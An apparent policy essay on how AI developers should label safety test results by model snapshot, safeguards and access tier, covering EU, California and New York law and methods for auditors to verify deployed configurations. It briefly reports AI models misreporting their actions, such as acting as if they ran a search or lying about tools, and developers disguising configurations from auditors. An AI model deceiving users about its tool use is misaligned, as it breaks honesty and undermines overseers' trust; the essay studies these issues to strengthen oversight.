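Of the three, only usage-weighted figures account for how often something happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that safety tests try both to stress a model in situations that almost never arise and to estimate how often it will misbehave in practice. They keep traditional tests for stressing the model and use replayed ChatGPT conversations for the estimates, much as OpenAI later used Codex tasks for Astra.

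The estimates were more reliable for predicting whether a problem would get better or worse than for predicting how often it would occur. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests built from difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the replay method predicted that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2.

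Even this method doesn't produce a weighted average over access tiers. Williams and colleagues excluded Enterprise, API and Codex traffic from their ChatGPT estimates, and say the results best represent the remaining traffic. In the worked example, the method would describe something like the chat tier and leave out the specialists.

They also found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but it supports the same conclusion as the 2.11% figure, that a weighted result needs a date and a description of the traffic. The same model can produce a different average a month later.

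An average across all messages can hide a serious problem that occurs rarely, as OpenAI's work on mental health shows. On deliberately difficult conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers only 27% of the time, according to OpenAI. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model had failed on all of those messages, its average failure rate would have risen by only about 0.01 percentage points. At a billion messages a day, that would be 100,000 bad answers daily.

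Rarer failures may not show up in the average at all. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including even one case.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a compromise between the average and the worst case. It estimates the probability that the model will misbehave on each query, then looks at the riskiest queries. The 99th percentile indicates roughly how likely the model is to misbehave on the riskiest of 100 queries, and the 99.99th does the same for 10,000. Much of the risk often comes from these few queries, and the risk grows with use. A developer could therefore publish a high percentile for each tier, chosen to match the number of queries the tier receives.

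Measuring such small probabilities would normally take a huge number of samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect harmful answers from it, and then correct for how much more likely those answers have become. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version as in the original gets a weight of one-thousandth. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so customers couldn't use it on a closed model. Its results for single requests also don't generalise well, because harmless-looking wording changes shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

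A usage-weighted figure depends on whether "use" means requests, users or something else. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Both measures are legitimate, but a company that wanted its product to look safe would presumably report the share of messages.

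In the worked example, the developer could weight the same three test results by requests, by users or by harmful attempts. The shares are again invented:

| Weighted by | Chat | API | Vetted | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.93% |
| Users | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.54% |
| Harmful attempts | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 1.13% |

Harmful attempts are the right weights for estimating harm, but they are the hardest to measure because a developer can count only the attempts it detects. Attackers who succeed unnoticed are missing from the data, and they may prefer particular tiers.

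### Which figure for which decision?

A company choosing a product needs the result for the tier it would buy, at the settings it would use. In the worked example, the relevant figures for an API customer are 2% for harmful requests and 3% for refusals. The weighted 0.93% would make the product look twice as safe as it is, and the 30% is for a product the customer probably can't get. The refusal rate may well matter more to most buyers, because they run into wrongly refused requests every day and may never see an attack.

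When one successful attempt at misuse could do enormous damage, the worst case is the best guide to a release decision. The developer first needs to know what the model can do with safeguards removed. If that is dangerous, the developer should find the worst result across the tiers and settings it plans to offer, using requests that no tier should answer and a realistic limit on attempts. An average would be a poor basis for this decision because it doesn't show which tier to delay or restrict. Averages work quite well for wrongful refusals of legitimate requests, because each one usually does little harm and the total harm depends on how often they happen.

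An estimate of total harm requires more information than any of the three rules provides. If *N* is the number of harmful attempts, *a*ᵢ the share made through tier *i*, and *s*ᵢ the average damage from a success there, the expected harm is *N* × (*a*₁*r*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂*s*₂ + ... + *a*ₙ*r*ₙ*s*ₙ). The damage per success can matter more than the frequency of successes. If a success in the vetted tier does 100 times as much damage as one elsewhere, the harmful-attempt shares in the table imply that this tier accounts for under 3% of the successes but about 73% of the damage. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, so a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single number.

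Outsiders can rarely make such estimates themselves, because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and estimated the real misbehaviour rates to within a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Public data is therefore a reasonable substitute for private conversations when estimating misbehaviour in ordinary chat, but a poor one for the agentic products that many businesses now buy.

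A developer can publish more than one figure. Ghosh and colleagues built their tool with one view for researchers and another for policy readers, both drawn from the same results. A per-tier list could similarly serve several audiences. Readers can find the worst tier in the list, and can calculate the weighted average if the developer adds each tier's share of use, but they can't recover the list from "30%" or "0.93%".

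Exact shares of requests may be commercially sensitive, but rough ones would often be enough. If the developer in the worked example revealed only that the API handled about 9% of requests and the vetted tier less than 2%, readers could work out that the weighted figure was between 0.6% and 1.2%.

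## Could a law require configuration-by-configuration reporting?

Yes, and New York and the European Union may be able to do it without a new statute. New York's AI office could try to require it by regulation, and the European Commission could add it to the documentation that the AI Act requires developers to keep. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53. In all three places, requiring developers to label each result with the tested configuration would be much easier to justify than requiring them to test every tier, because they already have the information for the labels.

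### The EU could amend two annexes

The AI Office could act fastest by issuing guidance. It could tell signatories, for instance, that an evaluation is reproducible only if the record names the snapshot. But guidance can only interpret the Code, and the Code doesn't clearly require a score for each tier.

A revised Code could require configuration-by-configuration reporting, but only from developers that accepted the revision. The European Parliament's research service describes the Code as "a non-binding document" (EPRS, 2025), and the AI Act only lets the AI Office invite developers to sign. A signatory that disliked the new version could presumably withdraw and show by other means that it complies with the Act.

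A delegated act would also bind companies that never signed, such as Meta. This is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under a power the EU's legislators have given it. The European Commission's text of Article 53 contains two such powers:

- **Article 53(5)** lets the Commission detail measurement and calculation methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". It refers in particular to two points of Annex XI, which concern training compute and energy use. The words "in particular" leave room for safety tests, but a developer could dispute that reading.
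- **Article 53(6)** lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments". This is the better fit. The Commission could point to routers, adjustable reasoning effort and fallback models, all of which make a bare test score harder to interpret.

Annex XI lists what the AI Office and national authorities can request, and Annex XII lists what developers must give to companies that build on their models. By amending both, the Commission could ensure that the maker of a homework app learns which snapshot OpenAI tested. The amendments would not give the public this information, because the only document that Article 53 requires developers to publish is a summary of their training data. Requiring wider publication would mean changing the Code's rule on public summaries or the Act itself.

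*Article 97* of the EU AI Act gives the Commission these powers for five years from August 1, 2024, and extends them automatically unless the EU's legislators object. Under *Article 112*, the Commission must evaluate by August 2, 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers, and review the whole Act a year later. The EU can amend the Act before either date, as it did in July 2026.

Developers can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. After that, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If the standard covered test documentation but omitted configuration labels, that omission could weaken any later argument that the Act requires them.

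In the meantime, the AI Office can request information from individual developers and evaluate models itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute says enforcement through these powers began on August 2, 2026. A request could reveal which configuration produced a doubtful result, but it wouldn't require all developers to report their configurations routinely.

### California would need an amendment

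SB 53 does not expressly authorize any agency to prescribe the contents of a transparency report. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

The Department of Technology's annual review is too narrow to fill the gap. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* limits it to three definitions, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the legislature as the recipient of the department's recommendations, first due by January 1, 2027. The department could perhaps recommend defining "frontier model" so that each version with its own safeguards counted separately and needed its own report. That would stretch the review's purpose, which is to keep the Act aimed at the most advanced models and developers. The legislature would still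 have to adopt the change.

The legislature could add a single sentence to the list of required contents, after the words "The results of those assessments". It could instead let an agency specify the details, which would make them easier to update. But agreeing on an agency would take longer than agreeing on a sentence, and no state office currently receives transparency reports.

### New York may already have the power

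New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) authorises New York's office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", and also lets it "consider" further reporting requirements. Because the Act already requires a summary of test results, a rule on what an adequate summary contains would arguably just implement that requirement. On this reading, the office could adopt such a rule whether or not the power to consider further requirements includes the power to impose them.

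In March 2026, New York's legislature repealed the duty to keep test records detailed enough for a test to be repeated. Developers could argue that the office can't restore by rule what lawmakers removed. But a label only identifies what the developer tested, and the same amendment gave the office its power to make rules. A narrow labelling rule would therefore have a fair chance in court, and a rule that demanded complete test records would have a much smaller one.

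The office might also use the disclosure statement that large developers must file before operating in the state. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Read literally, that phrase could cover a list of snapshots and access tiers. However, the items the section lists are company names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a court might limit the office to similar facts. The section also requires the office to publish only a list of the developers that have filed, so the details in the statements would mainly reach the regulator. A developer must renew its statement after any material change to the information in it, so if the statement had to list snapshots, each new one could require a new filing.

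The office has begun to specify other details. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that, under the state's guidance, summaries of risks from internal use are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. From January 2028, the office must report to the governor and legislature and can recommend changes to the Act, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

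In May 2026, Senator Gounardes introduced a bill that would go further. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 1, 2028 and review them every year. One standard could require developers to commit in their frameworks to identifying the configuration behind every result, and that commitment would then bind them. But the standards would have to serve the bill's purpose of preventing unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk, so the office would need to explain how identifying configurations serves that purpose.

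### What car regulation gets right

US vehicle rules use worst-case, per-model and production-weighted figures side by side. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the methods in parts 86 and 600 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Purpose | Figure |
|---|---|
| Certifying exhaust emissions | Test of the configuration expected to be worst within a group of similar vehicles |
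| Informing buyers about fuel economy | A label value for each model type |
| Limiting the fleet's fuel use | A production-weighted average for the manufacturer |

Part 600 defines a vehicle configuration as a combination of basic engine, engine code, weight class, transmission configuration and axle ratio. The engine code covers calibration as well as hardware, so two cars with identical engines can be different configurations if the manufacturer tuned them differently. A definition of an AI configuration could similarly count two systems as different configurations if their classifiers use different thresholds. A model type is broader than a configuration, combining only the car line, basic engine and transmission class, so one label can cover several configurations.

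The rules also specify how to calculate the average. For each model, a manufacturer divides the number of cars it made by the model's miles per gallon. It then adds up the results and divides its total number of cars by that sum. For equal numbers of cars at 20 and 60 miles per gallon, this gives 30 rather than the simple average of 40, because the less efficient cars burn most of the fuel. An AI law that asked for a "weighted average" without a formula would let developers choose whether to weight by requests, users or harmful attempts.

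Manufacturers don't have to test every configuration, but their data for the fleet average must represent at least 90% of production, counted by configuration. A similar rule for AI would also need a worst-case rule. In the earlier invented example, consumer chat handled 90% of requests, so the developer could meet the target without testing the vetted tier, which complied with 30% of harmful requests.

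Unlike SB 53, Part 600 also has a numerical trigger for changes during production. For example, adding an axle ratio at least 10% larger than the largest one tested requires new fuel economy data. Regulators could set similar triggers for changes to a reasoning limit or the number of tool calls, although a 10% change in a system prompt is harder to define.

The comparison with cars fails in several places. A manufacturer can count the cars it has built, and most of a car stays the same after it leaves the factory, even though many cars now receive software updates. An AI developer can change the product for every customer overnight, and customers can switch tiers the next day, so an annual certificate would go out of date much faster.

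It is also easier to predict which car will perform worst than which AI configuration will. A heavier vehicle generally needs more fuel, but few people would have guessed that gpt-oss-120b was less safe at low reasoning effort than at high. Car makers also use a standard laboratory driving cycle, and no equivalent exists for attacks on AI safeguards. The vehicle rules are therefore a good model for defining configurations and choosing figures, but not for deciding which AI configuration to test.

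### A closer precedent in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires separate accuracy figures for software that companies can change at any time. Under Articles 15 and 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation for each official EU language, so they can't hide a poor result in one language behind a good result in another.

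Article 15 also lets the Commission prescribe templates for these reports, and it adopted them in November 2024. Article 42 lets the largest platforms remove confidential or dangerous details from the public versions of their risk assessments and audit reports, but they must send the complete versions to the Commission and the national regulator, with reasons for the removals. An AI configuration rule would need a very similar arrangement.

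The precedent is itself incomplete, since an accuracy figure for a language doesn't identify which version of the moderation software produced it. Languages are also more stable than access tiers, which a developer can merge, rename or close. An AI law would need to define a tier by its safeguards and users, so that a developer couldn't avoid reporting on one by merging it with another.

### Secrets and attackers

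Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) warns that SB 53 will force developers to balance transparency against the risk of exposing trade secrets. Configuration labels would expose fairly little, because customers already request models by dated snapshot names, choose the reasoning effort and know which tier they pay for. The names of unreleased snapshots and secret government tiers are more sensitive, so developers should be able to redact them.

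If the fields were mandatory, the existing redaction rules would also be more useful, because a California developer that withheld the snapshot could not just leave it out and would have to justify the redaction.

If a detail would help attackers, the developer could give it only to the regulator. For example, the public label could say that an input classifier was on without stating its threshold. The list of untested tiers is the most difficult field, because it might show attackers where to look for weaknesses. Attackers can already probe any product they can access, so the added danger is probably small. If the danger is significant, the developer could publish the number of untested tiers and name them only to the regulator.

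This solution requires a confidential channel. In the EU, Article 53 already protects the documentation that authorities receive, including trade secrets. New York has a partial channel, since the New York State Senate's text exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests once the office passes them to another government body. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If that platform also carried configuration reports, California could see a full report filed in New York without making the developer file it twice.

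### Cost, and rules that age badly

Labels require no new tests. A duty to report results for every configuration would take much more work: 12,000 hours of expert attacks in the earlier example with 120 combinations.

A law could instead require safeguard tests on only the most-used tier and the least restricted tier, which would take about 200 hours at the same rate. The developer would also run its capability tests on the version with the fewest safeguards, as the EU Code already expects. These tests would miss some dangerous combinations of settings, but they would prevent a developer from reporting only its best-protected product.

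The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises a different problem, which is that fixed rules become outdated as the technology improves. If algorithms double in efficiency every 16 months, as the paper suggests they often do, then after four years a developer would need only an eighth as much computing power to train an equally capable model. A model that once took just over 10^26 operations to train, SB 53's threshold, could then be trained with about 1.25 × 10^25 and fall outside the law. A mandatory benchmark or scaffold could also become obsolete.

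Lawmakers can reduce this risk by prescribing what a developer must disclose about a test, but not how to run it. For example, a field for the number of attempts will remain useful even if every current hacking benchmark disappears. The list of required disclosures also needs an open item for other settings that materially affected the result. Without one, the list would not have covered processor type, which changed Mythos Preview's score on the training-speed test.

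The foundation also worries that reporting will become a formality. That risk is serious when the law requires a summary, because a company can reuse the same reassuring paragraph for every model. A snapshot identifier is harder to turn into boilerplate, but a developer could still write something as vague as "standard protections" in the "safeguards" field, and a regulator would have to reject such answers.

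### Could US developers refuse to speak?

The First Amendment limits laws that compel companies to speak, so a developer might challenge a reporting duty on those grounds. The outcome would depend largely on what the law made the company disclose.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the US Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, which in that case was preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. A requirement to disclose a snapshot identifier or a list of active safeguards fits this standard well.

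Developers challenging such a law would rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that part of a California law on social media was probably unconstitutional. That part required companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, which the court said forced them to express views on controversial subjects. A law that made developers judge whether each tier was "acceptably safe" might face a similar objection.

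A law that requires labels would be much easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that requires safety judgements. But it is uncertain whether a court would apply the *Zauderer* standard to a system card, which is part technical report and part marketing. A developer could also argue that listing untested tiers forces it to confess to negligence. The best answer is to use neutral wording, such as "no result reported for this tier", and to let the developer add its reasons.

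### The smallest useful clause

A clause for a large developer's report could read:

> For each assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer shall identify the configurations on which it relied. For each configuration, the developer shall state (1) the snapshot identifier and whether users receive that snapshot; (2) the safeguards active during the test; (3) the reasoning effort, tools, surrounding software, sampling, number of attempts, and any other setting known to have materially affected the result; and (4) the access tiers, if any, that the configuration covers. The developer shall also list the access tiers for which it reports no result.

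The clause applies to assessments as well as published scores, because otherwise a developer could avoid labels by publishing no numbers and writing only that it found the risk acceptable. The clause also lets a developer group tests that share a configuration, so a system card with 50 results might need only five full descriptions and a short label beside each result.

The label for Anthropic's virology score of 0.77 would show that the score came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot that no customer receives. The safeguards field for Fable 5 would have to include the fact that Opus 4.8 can answer in its place. The first field for the GPT-5 jailbreak results would list the dated snapshot that the homework company couldn't find.

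In the EU, the Commission could add a configuration-by-configuration reporting requirement to Annex XI, with a version for business customers in Annex XII, but the wording would need to refer to systemic risk. New York's office could propose the requirement as a rule on the contents of the required summaries. California's lawmakers could add it to SB 53, where the existing provisions on redactions and penalties would apply.

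The clause doesn't require developers to run new tests, so it would not produce a score for every tier. But a company that had to publish "vetted specialists: no result reported" would have to explain the gap to customers, journalists and regulators, and might decide it was easier to run the test.

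## Could an auditor check the reported configuration?

An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could check most of the details in a configuration label. An outsider can sometimes tell that a closed model has changed, but can't show that it is the one the developer tested. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand the missing evidence, while California's Attorney General has no routine access to it.

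Suppose a developer reports that its model complied with 2% of harmful requests through the API, and labels the result with a snapshot, a list of safeguards and a reasoning setting. If the developer also publishes a usage-weighted average, an auditor has four claims to check:

| Claim | Main evidence | Outsider | Auditor the developer admits | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the snapshot it names | Hash of the weights, run logs | Can rerun the test if the weights are public | Can check, with the logs and weights | Can demand the evidence |
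| The stated safeguards and settings were active | Run logs, transcripts | Can read any published samples | Can check, if the logs are complete | Can demand the evidence |
| Users in the stated tier get the same configuration | Deployment records, tests of the live service | Can detect some changes | Can check for the period of the audit | Can demand the evidence |
| The usage shares are right | Request counts, traffic samples | Cannot check | Can check, if the counts are complete | Can demand the evidence |

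An auditor that a developer lets in sees only what their contract allows, so a regulator matters most when the developer refuses to hand something over.

### Did the developer test the snapshot it names?

The best evidence is a hash of the weights. The developer would calculate it when the test ran and store it in the run log, an automatic record of the software and options used. The auditor would later hash the archived weights and compare the two hashes. Publishing the hash would reveal almost nothing about the weights.

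Replicate already uses content hashes and keeps old versions of its deployments available. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records a deployment's hash can later verify that the host is serving an identical copy. But customers can't hash files on someone else's server, so they have to trust Replicate to calculate and report the hash honestly. Even so, hashes would catch many accidental mix-ups.

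A developer could also hash the system prompt, the classifier and its blocking threshold, and publish the hashes without revealing the contents. The threshold needs extra protection because an attacker could hash every plausible value and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number before hashing, and can give that number to the auditor.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the test ran on those weights, because someone could have put the wrong hash in the log. The auditor should therefore rerun part of the test. If the true compliance rate is 2%, a rerun with 500 fresh requests should produce about 10 harmful answers. An auditor who flagged the report at 17 or more would be wrong about an accurate report less than 3% of the time, and would catch a true rate of 5% about 97% of the time. A smaller error, such as a true rate of 2.5%, would usually go undetected.

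### Were the stated safeguards and settings active?

Run logs should show the system prompt, classifier version, reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts. The auditor can compare the logs with a random sample of transcripts. For example, a transcript in which the model uses a web browser would contradict a "no tools" label.

The auditor also needs logs of the runs the developer didn't report. If a developer ran a 500-request test five times on a model with a true rate of 2% and published only the run with the lowest rate, it would report about 1.3% on average, and every line of the published label could still be correct. The auditor could find the other four runs by comparing the test logs with records of computing use, which are harder to leave incomplete because other teams rely on them.

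Checking a reported configuration takes time and inside information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists deployment configurations, safeguard details and the developer's own test results among the information that evaluators could receive. It reports that evaluators often get only limited information and may be unable to verify it. It also reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations.

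### Do users get the same configuration?

Deployment records show which snapshot, prompt and classifier the developer sent to each tier, and when. They should also show gradual rollouts and experiments, during which two customers in one tier may get different configurations. The auditor can then test whether the live service matches the records.

Researchers have developed statistical tests for the model behind an API. One of the best known comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2025). It works roughly as follows:

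1. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.
2. For each prompt, the tester compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which the text matches.
3. Let *A* be the average similarity among the trusted copy's answers, *B* the average among the API's answers, and *C* the average between the two groups. The test statistic is *A* + *B* − 2*C*. It should be close to zero if both groups come from the same model.
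4. The tester works out how large the statistic could be by chance, for instance by repeatedly shuffling the answers into two random groups. If the real value is larger than 95% of the chance values, the test reports a difference.

The last step sets the false alarm rate at 5%. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of altered models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. False alarms would account for only one or two of those. The result doesn't show that the hosts were dishonest, because a host might have compressed the weights to save memory.

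An auditor who ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but the auditor would need more samples to keep the same detection rate.

### What the statistical test misses

The test requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can download Llama, but only OpenAI and those it gives access to can run a known copy of GPT-6 Astra. An outsider could instead compare the API's current answers with last month's. A difference would show that something had changed, but not which version, if either, OpenAI had tested.

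The test can also miss a changed safeguard. Suppose the prompts ask the model to continue encyclopedia articles, and the developer switches off its classifier for biological weapons. None of the prompts would have triggered the classifier, so switching it off would not change the distribution of answers. The test would still raise an alarm only 5% of the time, its false alarm rate, however many answers the auditor collected. To detect the change, the auditor would have to include requests that the old classifier blocked, and some close to its threshold in case the developer had only loosened it. An ordinary customer who sent such requests might lose their account.

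Partial substitution is also hard to detect. If a service sends a random 10% of requests to another model, the difference that the test estimates is a hundredth as large as after a complete switch, so the auditor would need roughly 100 times as many samples to detect it equally well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues likewise found that subtle or deliberately disguised substitutions are hard to detect using only text.

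Tests can be more sensitive if the API reveals log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or word fragment). Chauvin and colleagues reported in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, even when each request returns only one token. But developers have a reason to withhold them, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note. A developer could instead give them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

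A dishonest developer could also recognise the auditor's account and give it a better-protected version. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. Auditors should therefore send some requests through ordinary accounts that the developer can't link to them.

### Attested hardware

Attested hardware could reduce how much the auditor has to trust the developer. A special chip measures the software and weights that a server loads, and signs the measurement with a key that the server's operator can't read. The auditor checks that the signature is genuine and that the measurement matches the tested configuration. Unlike an ordinary hash, the signed measurement doesn't depend on the developer's word, but the auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

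The EU Code's security appendix already lists this kind of hardware, attested "trusted execution environments", as a way to protect unreleased weights while they are in use. A developer that installed them to prevent theft could presumably adapt them to prove which weights it was serving.

The proof would cover only what the chip measured. If the classifier ran on another server, or a router sent some requests to an older model, those parts would need their own measurements. The auditor would also have to know that users' requests went to the attested servers. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving access tools, including secure enclaves, probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. For now, hashes and logs are more practical.

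### Are the usage shares right?

Only the developer or the company hosting the model can count every request. An auditor can compare those counts with billing records, then check whether each request in a random sample is in the right tier.

In the earlier invented example, vetted specialists made 1% of requests, and their tier complied with 30% of harmful requests. A random sample of 10,000 requests would estimate the specialists' share of requests to within about 0.2 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. If chat's share were off by the same amount in the opposite direction, the usage-weighted figure of 0.93% would change by only about 0.06 points, so sampling error is a minor problem.

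Missing records could distort the weighted figure much more. If the developer left the specialist tier out of the database, the figure would fall to about 0.64%, and no sample from the database would reveal the omission. The auditor should therefore start with a list of products and customers from another source, such as sales contracts, and check that the database includes them all.

Traffic samples also raise privacy problems because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. To check the shares, however, an auditor needs only the tier, time and configuration of each request, not its text. The Code already lists privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis as examples of ways to monitor a model after release. Weighting by *harmful* attempts would be more intrusive because a person or software would have to read requests to decide which are harmful.

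### What the EU's AI Office can demand

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can obtain evidence from developers whether or not they have signed the Code. Article 91 lets the European Commission, through the AI Office, request the documentation that developers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. This could include run logs and deployment records. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself when that information is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

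Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, or refuses access to a model. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. A false label in an answer to the AI Office could therefore cost a developer far more than one in a California transparency report, where the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

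The Office has been able to use its powers since August 2026. They are well suited to investigating a suspicious result, but checking every result in every Model Report would take a great many technical staff. The Office would do better to check results at random, because developers wouldn't know which results it would pick and would have to keep good records for all of them.

### What outside evaluators get under the Code

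Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also show the evaluators both versions' chains of thought, where available. The duty doesn't apply to models that count as "similarly safe or safer".

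With both versions, an evaluator could check the published scores by rerunning a hacking test without safeguards and then seeing how much the safeguards block. But the measure doesn't entitle evaluators to see run logs, hashes or deployment records, so they couldn't confirm which snapshot produced the original score. It also doesn't guarantee access to the most widely used version if a more capable one is available. The signatory chooses the evaluators, although it must publish suitable selection criteria.

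The measure protects evaluators reasonably well. Signatories may not train on evaluators' tests without permission or take "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules such as those on user data and public safety. Signatories can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings.

Signatories must also have independent evaluators run their own tests on the model before release, unless the model is similarly safe or a proper search finds no qualified evaluators. The Code mentions third-party auditors who give wider assurance about risk management, but only "if available". It doesn't require anyone to audit the Model Report's labels.

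### Audits under American state laws

Illinois requires annual compliance audits from 2028. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework without rerunning a test or checking that a published score belongs to the named snapshot. The auditor would have a more direct reason to check the reported configuration if the developer had promised in its framework to record configurations accurately. The auditor might also check it under the state's ban on misleading statements, if they treated accurate reporting as part of compliance.

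California considered a similar rule, which would have required large developers to get an independent audit every year from 2030, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis of the bill. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol, and identified any parts of the protocol too vague to assess. Identifying vague parts would have been especially useful for configurations, because a promise to test "with appropriate safeguards" is so vague that almost any configuration would satisfy it.

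The clause would also have given auditors access to all materials the developer produced to comply with the Act, and anything else reasonably necessary. Auditors would have sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General within 30 days and faced fines of up to $10,000 for violations. The enacted version of SB 53 has no audit requirement.

The committee chose 2030 to give the auditing market time to grow. It noted that the same concern about a shortage of qualified auditors had come up with AB 1405, another California bill. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, while SB 813 proposed that the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Enrolment could make bad auditors easier to identify. A certificate would help verify a reported configuration only if it named the version the certifier examined and expired when that version changed.

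### How much assurance should an audit give?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. As the levels rise, auditors depend less on information from the company and move from mainly assessing a particular system to examining the whole organisation.

| Level | Status and recommended use |
|---|---|
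| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company |

Checking the reported configuration against the developer's logs would catch careless errors, but a determined company could forge the logs. Ruling out forgery would take something close to AAL-4. Most configuration errors are probably innocent, like the misconfigured HealthBench run that OpenAI corrected, so a modest audit would still be well worthwhile.

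Any audit of a live service also needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that it lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For a configuration, the assumption could be that the hashes of the weights, system prompt and classifier have not changed. If one did, the audit would no longer cover the product until somebody had checked the change. Automated monitoring could detect such changes between full audits.

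In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily committed to embedding evaluators from outside organisations, and a voluntary White House accord provided for external auditors. Embedded evaluators could be very useful for checking configurations because they could watch a test run instead of reconstructing it from records months later. Their usefulness depends on whether the companies let them see the logs and publish their findings.

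### Contracts and independence

Many outsiders can't test a service freely even when it is open to them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking and competitive use, except where its terms allow them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses on competing products that could plausibly cover some benchmarking. The host Together AI also bans benchmarking.

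Companies do enforce such clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat an academic the same way. But the risk of losing API access may still deter researchers who depend on it.

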